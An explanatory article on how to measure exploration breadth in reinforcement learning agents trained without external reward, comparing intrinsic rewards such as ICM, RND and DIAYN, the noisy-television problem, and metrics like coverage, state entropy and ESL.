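# Measuring how broadly agents explore when they are given no external reward

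## What drives an agent that has no external reward, and what would broad exploration mean?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by acting and observing the results. Usually a designer supplies a reward, a number that measures how well the program is doing, and training changes the program's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Exploring then means trying things whose reward is unknown, and a program that never does so may never find any reward. Researchers have also built programs that explore without an external reward, and more recently they have left language models running in simulated worlds with no assigned task. Without a common score, researchers need other ways to measure how widely such programs explore, and these measures can rank the same programs differently.

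### Agents, environments and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the field's basic loop, in which an agent acts on an environment, receives an observation and uses it to choose the next action. For example, the agent might be a simulated robot and the environment a house of eight rooms connected in a ring. The playroom has a box of blocks, the living room has a television showing static, and the workshop has a bench with ten unlabelled switches, each of which operates a gadget on the bench. At every time step the robot takes an action, such as stepping forward, grasping or pressing, and receives an observation, here a picture from its camera. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns what it has observed into the next action. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the simulator puts everything back and starts again.

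The state is the full condition of the house at one moment, including where the robot stands, where each block lies and which switches are on. The camera shows only a fraction of this. In Murphy's example, a picture of a door could come from many different places. To count the states an agent has visited, we therefore have to choose a state representation, which is a rule for deciding which observations count as the same state. The house has eight states if the rule records only the room. Recording the position of each block as well makes the number enormous, and a robot can then keep reaching new states indefinitely without ever leaving the playroom.

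An extrinsic reward is a score from the environment or the designer that measures how well a task is going, such as one point for each block carried to the kitchen. An intrinsic reward is a score the agent computes from its own experience, such as a point for reaching a place unlike any it has seen. The same learning algorithm can work with both. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) train their agent on the sum $r_t = r_t^i + r_t^e$ of the intrinsic and extrinsic reward at step $t$. In their experiments without extrinsic reward, $r_t^e$ is zero throughout.

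External and intrinsic rewards behave differently over time. An agent given an external reward for carrying a block to the kitchen gets the same one point on the hundredth delivery as on the first. An intrinsic reward changes as the agent gains experience. Pressing a switch may give a large reward at first and almost none once its effect is familiar. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) had to allow for this change in the training method they describe in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*.

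An agent can also act without either kind of reward. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) uses the term blind exploration for an agent that picks actions at random and ignores everything it has observed. This is inefficient, since the time a random walk takes can grow exponentially with the size of the environment. It is still useful for comparison, and many experiments include a random baseline, an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random.

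### Three families of intrinsic reward

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 intrinsic objectives and grouped them by the quantity each reward is computed from. Curiosity methods use the agent's predictions, entropy methods use the distribution of states it has visited, and competency methods use the relation between its choices and their consequences. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, a benchmark for agents trained without extrinsic reward, used roughly the same groups, which they called knowledge-based, data-based and competence-based respectively. The boundaries are loose, since state marginal matching is classed under competence in the benchmark and under entropy in the later comparison. Keller and colleagues offer their scheme only as a way of organising the field.

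Curiosity methods pay for failed predictions. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) of Pathak and colleagues, an encoder turns each observation into a list of features $\phi(s)$, and a forward model takes the current features and the chosen action and predicts the next features. The reward is the squared error of that prediction,

$$r_t^i = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

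where $\hat\phi$ is the prediction and $\eta$ a scaling constant. The forward model keeps training on the agent's experience, so the error for a given switch shrinks with each press.

Predicting the raw picture would be simpler, but the agent could become absorbed in things it can't predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so the error never falls and the agent goes on watching. The television in the house has the same effect. To avoid this problem, the researchers train the encoder to produce features from which another network can infer which action led from one observation to the next. Static doesn't help with that task, so the training doesn't push the encoder to represent it. In a maze from the video game Doom, with no extrinsic reward, an agent trained this way often reached the farthest rooms, more than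 250 steps away, within episodes of 2,100 steps. Random agents tended to get stuck against walls. However, the published comparison consists of a handful of example maps, so it illustrates the difference more than it measures it.

Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, replaces the forward model with an artificial prediction problem. One network, $f$, has fixed random weights and converts each observation $x$ into a vector. A second network, $\hat f$, trains on the observations the agent has gathered so far to reproduce that vector, and the reward is the remaining error, $\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$. The error is small for observations like those already collected and large for unfamiliar ones. Because $f$ is fixed, the correct output for a given observation is always the same, unlike the outcome of a coin toss.

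Burda and colleagues tested RND on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms, and withheld the game's score from the agent. They counted the rooms it found, a number it could not see and was not trained to increase. In one run, the agent found 21. Agents found more rooms when the training method counted intrinsic reward beyond the end of an episode (a "game over") than when it stopped there. Burda and colleagues had expected this because a risky jump towards an unseen room is worth attempting if losing a life does not cancel the value of what the agent discovers in the next game.

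Entropy methods drop prediction and pay for being somewhere sparsely visited. The example here is Active Pre-Training (APT), from Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*. It encodes an observation as a point $z$ in a learned space, finds the $k$ nearest points among a sample of the agent's stored experience, and computes

$$r = \log\Big(c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert z - z^{(j)} \rVert^{n}\Big),$$

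where $z^{(j)}$ are those neighbours, $n$ is the number of dimensions of the space and $c$ is a constant set to 1. An observation identical to its neighbours earns $\log 1 = 0$, and an isolated one earns more. Suppose the robot can predict exactly what it will find in the pantry but has hardly ever gone there. ICM pays almost nothing for the visit and APT pays well. Keller and colleagues draw the same contrast: entropy rewards encourage wide coverage even where the environment's behaviour is already predictable.

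Competency methods score what an agent can reliably bring about. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, DIAYN, which draws a skill number $z$ at random at the start of each episode and feeds it to the policy throughout. A second network, the discriminator, estimates which skill is running from the states the agent visits. The reward is $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the true skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. With six equally likely skills, the agent earns $\log 6$, about 1.79, in a state where the discriminator is certain of the true skill, and zero in a state where the discriminator gives it a probability of 1/6. Agents with simulated bodies learned to run, hop and flip this way, without any reward specific to those behaviors.

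Researchers disagree about how widely such an agent explores. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a slight difference in states is enough to tell two skills apart, even if the skills are not meaningfully diverse. For example, the robot could make its skills distinguishable by standing in six different corners of the kitchen. To prevent this, Eysenbach and colleagues add a term to the objective that favors acting as randomly as possible within each skill, so skills must move away from one another to stay recognisable. They prove that in simple grid worlds the best solution divides all the states evenly among the skills. Liu and Abbeel object that methods of this type do not explicitly encourage exploration, and they credit DIAYN with efficient exploration only where the agent reads coordinates instead of images. Both positions can hold, because the objection concerns what training actually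 reaches, which may not be the best possible solution described by the proof.

### Language-model agents without a task

A language-model agent left to itself usually has no such formula. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave coding assistants control of a body on a simulated island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left thirteen of them there for thirty hours each. A control program opened every session with the word "Begin" and prompted the assistant to continue whenever it stopped. The assistants received no score, and the model's weights did not change. Each assistant could carry experience from one hour to the next only through text files it wrote. This is a task-free run, in which the agent has an environment and the means to act in it but no assigned task.

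Such an agent's behaviour has to come from its earlier training and its prompt, which here included a workspace file describing the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. To see how much the behaviour depended on that description, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a shorter system prompt. They do not claim to know the mechanism inside the model. With ICM or APT, an observer can tell from the formula what the agent is rewarded for, but this agent has no such formula.

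The methods are still similar. Cloos and colleagues mapped where each body went, much as one would map a robot's path through a maze. They also had a language model read the transcripts and label each stretch of activity, then counted the different labels for each agent.

### Four meanings of broad exploration

Pathak and colleagues define a good exploration policy as one that visits as many states as possible even without any goals. The usual measure of this kind of breadth is coverage, the share of possible states, places or items the agent has reached at least once. Breadth can also mean visiting states evenly, which state entropy measures. It can also mean trying many kinds of activity, or learning a lot about how the environment works and so reducing uncertainty about what actions do.

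Four invented robots show that an agent can explore broadly in one sense and narrowly in another. Each spends one 1,000-step episode in the same house. The runner makes a single quick lap and then paces the kitchen. The patroller circles the house at a steady speed and touches nothing. The builder starts in the playroom and stays there, stacking, sorting, lining up and throwing blocks. The tester starts in the workshop and presses switches until it can predict what each one does.

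| Robot | Rooms reached (of 8) | Time in its most-visited room | Kinds of activity | Switches it can predict (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 8 | about 95% | 1 | 0 |
| Patroller | 8 | 12.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Builder | 1 | 100% | 9 | 0 |
| Tester | 1 | 100% | 1 | 10 |

Coverage does not distinguish the runner from the patroller. The builder and the tester have hardly explored if judged by rooms visited, but each ranks first in a different column.

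The table also doesn't show how much its results depend on how we define a state and test learning. If a state includes the arrangement of the blocks, the builder has reached hundreds of states and overtakes both walkers on coverage. If the test of learning is to draw a floor plan, the runner and the patroller pass and the tester fails. Laskin and colleagues found it hard to devise a general measure of how diverse an agent's data are, and instead judged their agents by how quickly they learned later tasks.

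Coverage is a reasonable stand-in for learning when an agent can learn something from every new place. It is a poor one for the patroller, which learns very little from its second lap of an unchanged house and would learn nothing from its hundredth. Amin and colleagues distinguish methods that reduce an agent's prediction errors from methods that maximise coverage, but they add that more coverage essentially means learning more about the environment. Keller and colleagues are more guarded and call coverage a useful proxy that does not specify what an agent should learn about its world.

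The separation also appears in real runs. One of the thirteen island agents, agent 12, laid out a figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive hourly sessions. The figures included an anchor, a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat, and it chose each one by checking a list of what it had already made. In thirty hours it never stood on a raised platform, and it was the only agent whose notes never recorded the combination of jumping and moving that the others used to climb. It explored narrowly when measured by places reached. Whether it explored a wide range of activities depends on the labels, since it did dozens of different things if every figure counts separately but spent most of its run on one if they all count as laying patterns.

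## Why can two agents not be compared by the rewards they give themselves?

When two agents give themselves an intrinsic reward at every step, the one with the larger total may have explored less. Comparing totals does work with extrinsic rewards. If two robots earn a point for each block they carry to the kitchen, the one with 40 points has delivered more blocks than the one with 25.

### Units, shrinking rewards and home advantage

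Different intrinsic rewards measure different quantities. ICM's reward is a squared distance between lists of features, and DIAYN's is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) compares seven methods, whose formulas also include a variance, a distance to the nearest remembered state and a difference between the logarithms of two errors. With six skills, a DIAYN reward of 1.79 means that the discriminator is certain which skill is running. The same reward from ICM can't be interpreted without knowing how large the features are, because doubling every feature would quadruple it.

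Using the same formula for both agents doesn't make their rewards comparable. Two ICM agents each train an encoder on their own experience, so a distance of 1 can mean a trivial change in one agent's features and a large change in the other's. Two RND agents usually start from different random networks.

Researchers rescale intrinsic rewards to help agents train, not to compare them. *RLeXplore* (2024) reports that the scale of these rewards can be arbitrary and can vary greatly over time, and that with almost every intrinsic reward tested, agents failed to explore unless the rewards were normalised. For RND, Burda and colleagues divide the reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, which are sums of reward over time. This makes training more stable but removes information needed to compare agents, because two agents end up with the same normalised rewards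 even if one's raw rewards are all ten times larger than the other's.

*Beyond Surprise* (2023) gives an example of how raw rewards mislead. Method A gives a reward of 200 at every step, while method B gives 1 at novel steps and 0 elsewhere. A's larger rewards wrongly suggest that it rewards novelty far more than B does. After we subtract each method's average, A's reward is zero at every step, while B's is still higher at novel steps. This adjustment shows which steps a method favours, but it also makes both averages zero, so we can't use the adjusted rewards to tell which of two agents met more novelty.

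Intrinsic rewards also shrink as an agent learns, so a low value is ambiguous. The runner from the invented house earns almost nothing from a curiosity reward once it knows the kitchen, and so does a robot that knows all eight rooms well. Hou and colleagues recorded a real case in Montezuma's Revenge, where their agent's intrinsic reward gradually decayed as the agent ran out of new things within reach, then jumped after about 20 million steps when it entered a new region. Someone who stopped the run just before the jump could have taken the low reward as a sign that little was left to find.

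Adding up the reward over the whole run also favours slow learners. Suppose two robots press the same switch repeatedly, and each starts with a prediction error of 1. The first robot's error halves with every press, so its total reward approaches 2. The second robot's error falls by 10% with each press, so its total approaches 10. The second robot collects about five times the reward from the same experience because its forward model learns more slowly.

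An observer could avoid these problems by recording what both agents experienced and then applying a single formula to both records. The scores would be in the same units, but the formula can favour one agent. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) computed state entropy for several agents in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. They regard the RND and ICM rewards as forms of state entropy, so they expected agents trained with either one to score well. An RND agent without access to the game score did come first in two Atari games, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. In Minecraft, however, a random agent scored 16.2 against 14.8 for RND, which Matusch and colleagues attribute to the many different images that random camera movements produce.

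### The noisy television

A high intrinsic reward can be as misleading as a low one. The standard example is a television whose channels change at random. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the curiosity reward as $-\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$, where $p$ is the probability the agent's model gave to the features it then observed. If the outcome is random, even a perfect model leaves an average reward equal to the entropy of that outcome. With such a model, a button that picks one of 30 channels at random gives a reward of $\log 30$, about 3.4, on every press, however many times the agent has pressed it, while a switch with a known effect gives $\log 1 = 0$.

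The reward mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, such as not knowing what an unpressed switch does, comes from a lack of experience and shrinks as the agent gathers data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and more data doesn't reduce it. An observer who sees only a high prediction error can't tell whether the agent is learning something new or watching random noise. Burda and colleagues add that a weak model or a camera that misses part of the scene can produce the same persistent error even when the environment isn't random.

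Burda and colleagues had not seen this effect in their experiments on games, so they built an environment to produce it. The agent started in the first room of a nine-room 3D maze and could move forwards, look left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It earned one point for reaching the goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained only on that point never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

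The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently in long enough runs. It did so both with features from a fixed random network and with the kind of features ICM uses, which were meant to leave out whatever the agent doesn't control. The ICM features probably didn't leave out the television because the agent could change its channel. A sudden change of picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the channel button, so an encoder trained to identify actions tends to represent the screen. Because the experiment used a goal reward, it measured how badly the television disrupted a search, not how much of the maze an agent without any external reward would have covered.

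One later remedy, ensemble disagreement, trains several forward models and rewards the agent according to the variance of their predictions. Their predictions about an unfamiliar switch differ because each model has learned from too little data. With enough experience of static, the models all predict the same average grey, so the variance falls even though every prediction remains wrong. Training and running several models requires more computation.

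Another remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning improvement in the agent's predictions. Hou and colleagues train a second network to estimate how large the forward model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the current error. Static gives roughly no reward because practice doesn't improve the agent's predictions of it. Under assumptions that include simple bell-shaped noise, they prove that this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero.

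They compared these methods in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car's state consists of its position and velocity. They divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited during training. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control. Setting it above zero froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers, so the agent could not reach new states while using it.

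| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on ICM-style features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The ranking of the agents depends on the environment. Prediction error is nearly the best of the four methods without noise but the worst with it. Learning progress did better on average than ensemble disagreement in the noisy version, but this lead is uncertain because there were only five runs and the results for learning progress varied widely (a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points). The agents also had three small extrinsic rewards at random places, so the experiment did not test exploration entirely without external reward.

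*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) shows most directly that an agent can earn a high reward while learning little. Its agents explore a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell's pattern is fixed, so an agent can learn it, while cells in the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. All agents trained the same kind of predictive model and differed only in their reward. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured each model's average error on the 450 learnable cells.

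An agent rewarded for raw prediction error finished with an error of 7.11, against 2.35 for a random agent. It moved into the random half of the grid within a few thousand steps and stayed there. Even a perfect model has an error of about 7.07 on the random cells, so the agent's own reward stayed high for the entire run. Bhaskara and Wang's method trains another network, a critic, to estimate how much error will remain after learning, and subtracts this from the current error. An agent using this method finished with an error of 1.86. However, a random agent does unusually well in a small grid with no obstacles, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method in larger environments.

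The comparison works because the same outside measure applies to every agent. The researchers also had to know which cells were learnable, which they could know only because they had built the grid. The state representation also made a large difference for RND, which finished at 2.22 with the agent's position as input and at 6.84 with pixels.

The problem remains despite these remedies. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on what curiosity would require in language-model agents, still describes the noisy television as a well-known difficulty for rewards based on surprise.

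### Judging agents by a score they never see

Burda and colleagues added the maze with the television late in a much larger experiment. They ran agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game's score only to evaluate the agents. They also hid the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it can reveal information about the score. In Breakout, for example, an agent that earns a point for every step it stays alive will do well.

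By this measure, agents using ICM-style features outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using random features did so in 70%. An appendix gives about 71% and 67% for most of the training period. In Super Mario Bros., the agent in a larger training run discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses without a reward for progress.

Breakout shows why the score often works as a measure of exploration. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and each brick is worth points. The pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict as bricks disappear, which gives a curious agent a reason to keep hitting them. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times, so the agent also learns to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often leads to a high score because game designers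 are good at setting up a curriculum, a sequence of challenges that guides the player through the task. Mario is an especially clear case, since the player finds new scenery by moving toward the end of the level.

Pong lacks this connection. The agent's rallies grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising bounces rather than points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the score was meaningless, so Burda and colleagues measured the length of the rallies instead. The rallies eventually became so long that the game's emulator malfunctioned and cycled through background colours at random. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents failed to beat a random agent. The researchers say this can happen when the score has little to do with exploration, or when the agent explores inefficiently. We can't tell from the score alone which explanation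 is right.

The measure is even weaker when an environment permits many different goals. Burda and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot, called Ant, whose usual reward is its progress along a track. A curious Ant can walk in any direction, but a long walk the wrong way earns no reward. The Minecraft task that Matusch and colleagues used rewards only collecting wood, although a player could do many other things. In our house, a hidden score for blocks delivered to the kitchen would give the patroller and the tester zero each, even though the patroller saw every room and the tester learned every switch.

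Ranking two agents by a score hidden from them can even put them in the wrong order for how broadly they explore. In Matusch and colleagues' data from Montezuma's Revenge, an ICM agent without access to the score earned less than a random agent, though both earned almost nothing. The ICM agent had the higher state entropy, at 7.9 against 7.2 for the random agent.

### Measuring the path that learning takes

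Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?*, compare agents by how their behaviour changes during training. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which is the share of time the agent spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less:

$$v_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

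Here $P$ is the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight on later steps shrinks.

To compare two policies, they use the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, a measure from the mathematics of optimal transport. We can picture each occupancy measure as a pile of sand spread over a map. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves. If neighbouring rooms are one unit apart, a robot that shifts all its time from one room to the next has moved a distance of 1, and a robot that shifts half its time has moved 0.5. (For simplicity, this example ignores the actions.)

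Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$. Adding up the distances between successive policies gives the path length, and Effort of Sequential Learning (ESL) divides this by the direct distance from the first policy to the optimal one:

$$C = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} W_1(v_{\pi_k}, v_{\pi_{k+1}}), \qquad \mathrm{ESL} = \frac{C}{W_1(v_{\pi_0}, v_{\pi_N})}, \qquad \pi_N = \pi^*,$$

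where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Nkhumise and colleagues average the ratio over repeated runs. A second index, the Optimal Movement Ratio, is the share of the path length made up of updates that brought the policy closer to the optimal one.

For example, suppose the rooms of the house are numbered 0 to 7 around the ring, and the reward makes staying in room 3 the best policy. During training, the robot's successive policies keep it in rooms 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3. The path length is 5 and the direct distance is 3, so the ESL is about 1.67. An ESL of 1 would mean learning had gone straight to the best policy. Four of the path's five units moved the robot closer to room 3, so the Optimal Movement Ratio is 0.8.

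ESL measures efficiency, so an agent that explores broadly can score badly on it. Nkhumise and colleagues trained several algorithms to cross a grid of 25 squares from one corner to the opposite one. UCRL2, an algorithm that tries different states and actions fairly evenly, had the most uniform visits but also the highest, and therefore worst, ESL, at 47.2. A version of the standard method Q-learning that always acted at random while gathering experience had the lowest, at 6.3.

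Without an extrinsic reward there is no optimal policy, so the denominator of the ratio is undefined. We could choose a reward afterwards, but the answer would depend on our choice. A reward for staying in the kitchen and a reward for staying in the workshop would give different ESL values for the same training history. The Optimal Movement Ratio has the same problem, because determining which updates were improvements requires an optimum.

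For training that never reaches the optimum, Nkhumise and colleagues propose using the final policy in place of the optimal one. They prove that this approximates the true ESL well when the two policies are close. That condition is meaningless for an agent with no task. Suppose a curious robot starts in room 0, settles in each room of the ring in turn, and returns to room 0. If we stop it in room 4, it has moved 4 units and is 4 units from its starting point, so the ratio is 1. In room 7, it has moved 7 units but is only 1 unit from the start, so the ratio is 7. When it returns to room 0, its distance from the start is zero and the ratio is undefined. The robot explored steadily throughout, so the ratio depends mostly on when we stopped it.

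The path length $C$ is well defined without a reward. It measures how much an agent's behaviour changed during training, and tracking it over time could reveal when the agent settled into a routine. But it doesn't measure how broadly the agent explored. The patroller visits all eight rooms evenly under one fixed policy, so its path length is zero, whereas a robot that switches its preference between two neighbouring rooms a hundred times has a path length of 100. This also helps explain why the randomly acting Q-learning agent had a low ESL: it gathered experience widely, but the policy it was learning changed little until it had found the best actions.

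Path lengths also depend on how researchers estimate them. Nkhumise and colleagues estimated each occupancy measure from sample runs of the policy, known as rollouts. In a grid where moves sometimes went astray, the average ESL of SAC, a common deep-learning algorithm, was 849 with one rollout per policy, 445 with six and 98 with 500. The direct distances changed far less, so most of the fall must have come from the path length, which counts chance differences between samples as movement at every update. The ranking of the four algorithms also changed. UCRL2 had the second-lowest ESL with six rollouts and the highest with 500. A fair comparison of path lengths would therefore need the same environment, distances between states and number of rollouts, as well as equally spaced snapshots of the policies.

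### What researchers measure instead

The simplest substitute is to count something specific to the environment, such as rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, levels in Mario or bounces in Pong. Such a count is easy to understand and has the same units for every agent. However, someone has to know the environment well enough to choose what to count, so, as Matusch and colleagues point out, the method can't be used in unknown environments.

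General information measures avoid this dependence. An observer can compute state entropy, information gain or empowerment (how much an agent's actions determine what happens next) from a record of any agent's experience, whatever reward the agent was following. It is less clear which aspects of behaviour these measures capture, and Matusch and colleagues correlated them with one another partly to find out.

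Researchers can also use people as a reference by letting them act freely in the same environment and measuring how far an agent's experience overlaps with theirs. This needs no task score, but it assumes that the people were exploring. Matusch and colleagues did not know what instructions their human players had received, so some may only have been trying to win. Their sets of human recordings were also relatively small.

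Other researchers set a downstream task after the exploration is over, to see whether the agent's experience helps with it. The task's reward is the same for every agent and does not influence the exploration. But the result depends on which tasks the researchers choose, and designing suitable ones again takes knowledge of the environment.

Finally, researchers can watch what the agents do. Burda and colleagues relied on this for Ant, whose distance along the track poorly reflected its exploration, and referred readers to a video in which it moves with something like a walk. Watching can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to count, such as a robot arranging its blocks in a spiral. But Matusch and colleagues note that visualisations alone do not support a quantitative comparison, so a video of Ant can show that it learned to walk but not whether it explored more than another agent.

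## How is the spread of visited states measured?

Coverage depends only on which states an agent visited. State entropy also depends on how often the agent visited each one, so the two measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### Two agents on a grid

Suppose an agent takes $T$ steps in an environment with a finite set $S$ of states, and spends $n(s)$ of those steps in state $s$. The states could be rooms, positions or, for a language-model agent, checkpoints in a game. Coverage is the share of states with at least one visit. State entropy uses the share of time spent in each state, $p(s) = n(s)/T$:

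$$C = \frac{|\{s : n(s) > 0\}|}{|S|}, \qquad H = -\sum_{s} p(s)\,\log_2 p(s).$$

Unvisited states add nothing to the entropy $H$ of the agent's state visits. The entropy is zero bits for an agent that stays in one state, and it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 |S|$, when the agent spends equal time in all $|S|$ states. $2^H$ is easier to interpret because it is the number of states in which an agent would have to spend equal time to get the same entropy.

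Imagine two agents that each take 1,000 steps in a grid of 100 cells (ignoring the steps needed to walk between cells). Agent A spends 901 steps in one cell and a single step in each of the other 99. Agent B visits 50 cells 20 times each and never enters the rest. For agent A,

$$H = -0.901\log_2 0.901 - 99 \times 0.001\log_2 0.001 \approx 0.14 + 0.99 \approx 1.12 \text{ bits}.$$

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
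|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| State entropy | 1.12 bits | 5.64 bits |
| Equivalent number of evenly used cells | 2.2 | 50 |
| Entropy as a share of the maximum (6.64 bits) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Visits to the least-visited cell | 1 | 0 |

Agent A visited twice as many cells as agent B, but its time is spread only about as widely as if it had divided it evenly between two cells. Which agent explored more depends on how many visits an agent needs to understand a cell. If one visit is enough, A understands the whole grid and B understands half of it. If it takes twenty visits, B understands 50 cells and A only one.

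Researchers often divide entropy by its maximum to get a number between 0 and 1. The scale is logarithmic, so a normalised entropy of 0.5 in the 100-cell grid corresponds to ten evenly used cells, not fifty.

Coverage and entropy belong to a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare visits. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, draw on this family for an exploration method they call ROVER. For separate states, the diversity of order $q$ is

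$$D_q = \Big(\sum_{s:\,p(s)>0} p(s)^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

At order 0, the formula gives the number of states reached, and as $q$ approaches 1 it approaches $2^H$. ROVER uses order 2, where the formula gives one divided by the probability that two visits drawn at random fall in the same state. Agent A has a diversity of 100 at order 0, 2.2 at order 1 and 1.2 at order 2, while agent B has 50 at every order.

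Another option is to judge an agent by its least-visited state, which favours A because B never visited half the grid. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) brings entropy-based, weighted-average and worst-case objectives into one framework. According to the paper, earlier work usually builds in a single criterion, which makes the alternatives hard to compare.

None of these measures accounts for how close cells are to each other. Agent B gets the same score whether its 50 cells form the left half of the grid or a checkerboard across all of it, although the checkerboard gives a better idea of the whole grid. Pratticò and colleagues account for this by measuring how similar two states are, rather than only whether they are the same, so visits to neighbouring cells count as partial repeats.

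Coverage and entropy also depend on the length of the run. An agent that jumps to a random cell at every step will cover about 63% of the grid in 100 steps and nearly all of it in 1,000. Comparing agents on either measure is therefore fair only if they have taken the same number of steps.

### When every agent reaches everything

Coverage stops distinguishing between agents once they have all reached every state. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, give a clear example. Their agent explores without an extrinsic reward by repeatedly choosing a goal and trying to reach it. It gives each possible goal $g$ the score

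$$\mathrm{SUN}(g \mid s) = \frac{V(s,g)}{n_g},$$

where $V(s,g)$ estimates how easily the agent can reach the goal from its current state $s$, and $n_g$ is the number of earlier visits to it. A high score therefore goes to a goal that is rarely visited but within reach. If the estimate is exact, an unreachable goal scores zero however novel it is.

Yang and colleagues compared this agent with a random one and with two other goal-choosing methods, AdaGoal and DISCOVER, which use disagreement among several learned estimates to find promising goals. They ran each method 20 times per environment. Three of the environments were gridworlds, where they counted each combination of a tile and an action as one state, so full coverage required taking every action on every tile.

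In ThreeRoom, the agent starts each episode in one of three unconnected rooms, and it starts in the third only 5% of the time. FourRoomStuck has a room that the agent can enter but not leave, and many actions there have no effect. The table gives scores averaged over all of training for these two gridworlds and for Pendulum, a simulated pendulum that the agent swings.

| Agent | ThreeRoom: coverage / entropy | FourRoomStuck: coverage / entropy | Pendulum: coverage / entropy |
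|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.996 / 0.944 | 0.997 / 0.977 | 0.827 / 0.934 |
| AdaGoal | 0.994 / 0.901 | 0.994 / 0.964 | 0.770 / 0.942 |
| DISCOVER | 0.994 / 0.920 | 0.995 / 0.952 | 0.763 / 0.941 |
| Random | 0.996 / 0.942 | 0.992 / 0.915 | 0.739 / 0.947 |

Every method eventually reached full coverage in the gridworlds. Average coverage is slightly below 1 because it includes the start of training. In FourRoomStuck, the difference between normalised entropies of 0.977 and 0.915 is larger than it appears. If there were 1,000 possible states, these values would correspond to about 850 and 560 evenly visited states.

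High entropy doesn't require a sophisticated exploration method. In ThreeRoom, the random agent had almost the same entropy as SUN and higher entropy than AdaGoal and DISCOVER. AdaGoal often chose goals in rooms it could not reach, while DISCOVER favoured goals near its starting points.

In Pendulum, the random agent had the highest entropy and the lowest coverage. To reach an unusual position and speed, the pendulum has to build up momentum by swinging repeatedly through common ones. An agent that reaches the rare states therefore also visits the common states many times, which lowers its entropy. For this reason, SUN's entropy fell during training even as its coverage rose. Someone who looked only at entropy would have concluded that SUN was exploring less.

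These comparisons favor SUN somewhat, because its score divides by the number of visits, which pushes the agent to visit states evenly. The Pendulum result is informative partly because it goes against this advantage.

### When states are continuous

Position and speed vary continuously, so an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. The simplest solution is to divide each dimension into intervals and treat each resulting bin as one state.

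Measured coverage depends on how the states are divided into bins. In Hou and colleagues' noise-free Mountain Car experiment, a curious agent covered 90.9% of 100 bins. Yang and colleagues reported average coverage of 64.5% for SUN in Mountain Car, but they divided position and velocity into 50 intervals each, which makes 2,500 combinations, and they counted actions separately. Their total also included combinations the car can't physically reach. Because of these differences, we can't use the two percentages to judge which agent explored more.

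Bins become useless as the number of dimensions grows. With 25 dimensions, splitting each one in half produces about 33.5 million bins, and 5,000 observations can fill at most 0.015% of them. Without any splits, there is only one bin, and every agent fills it.

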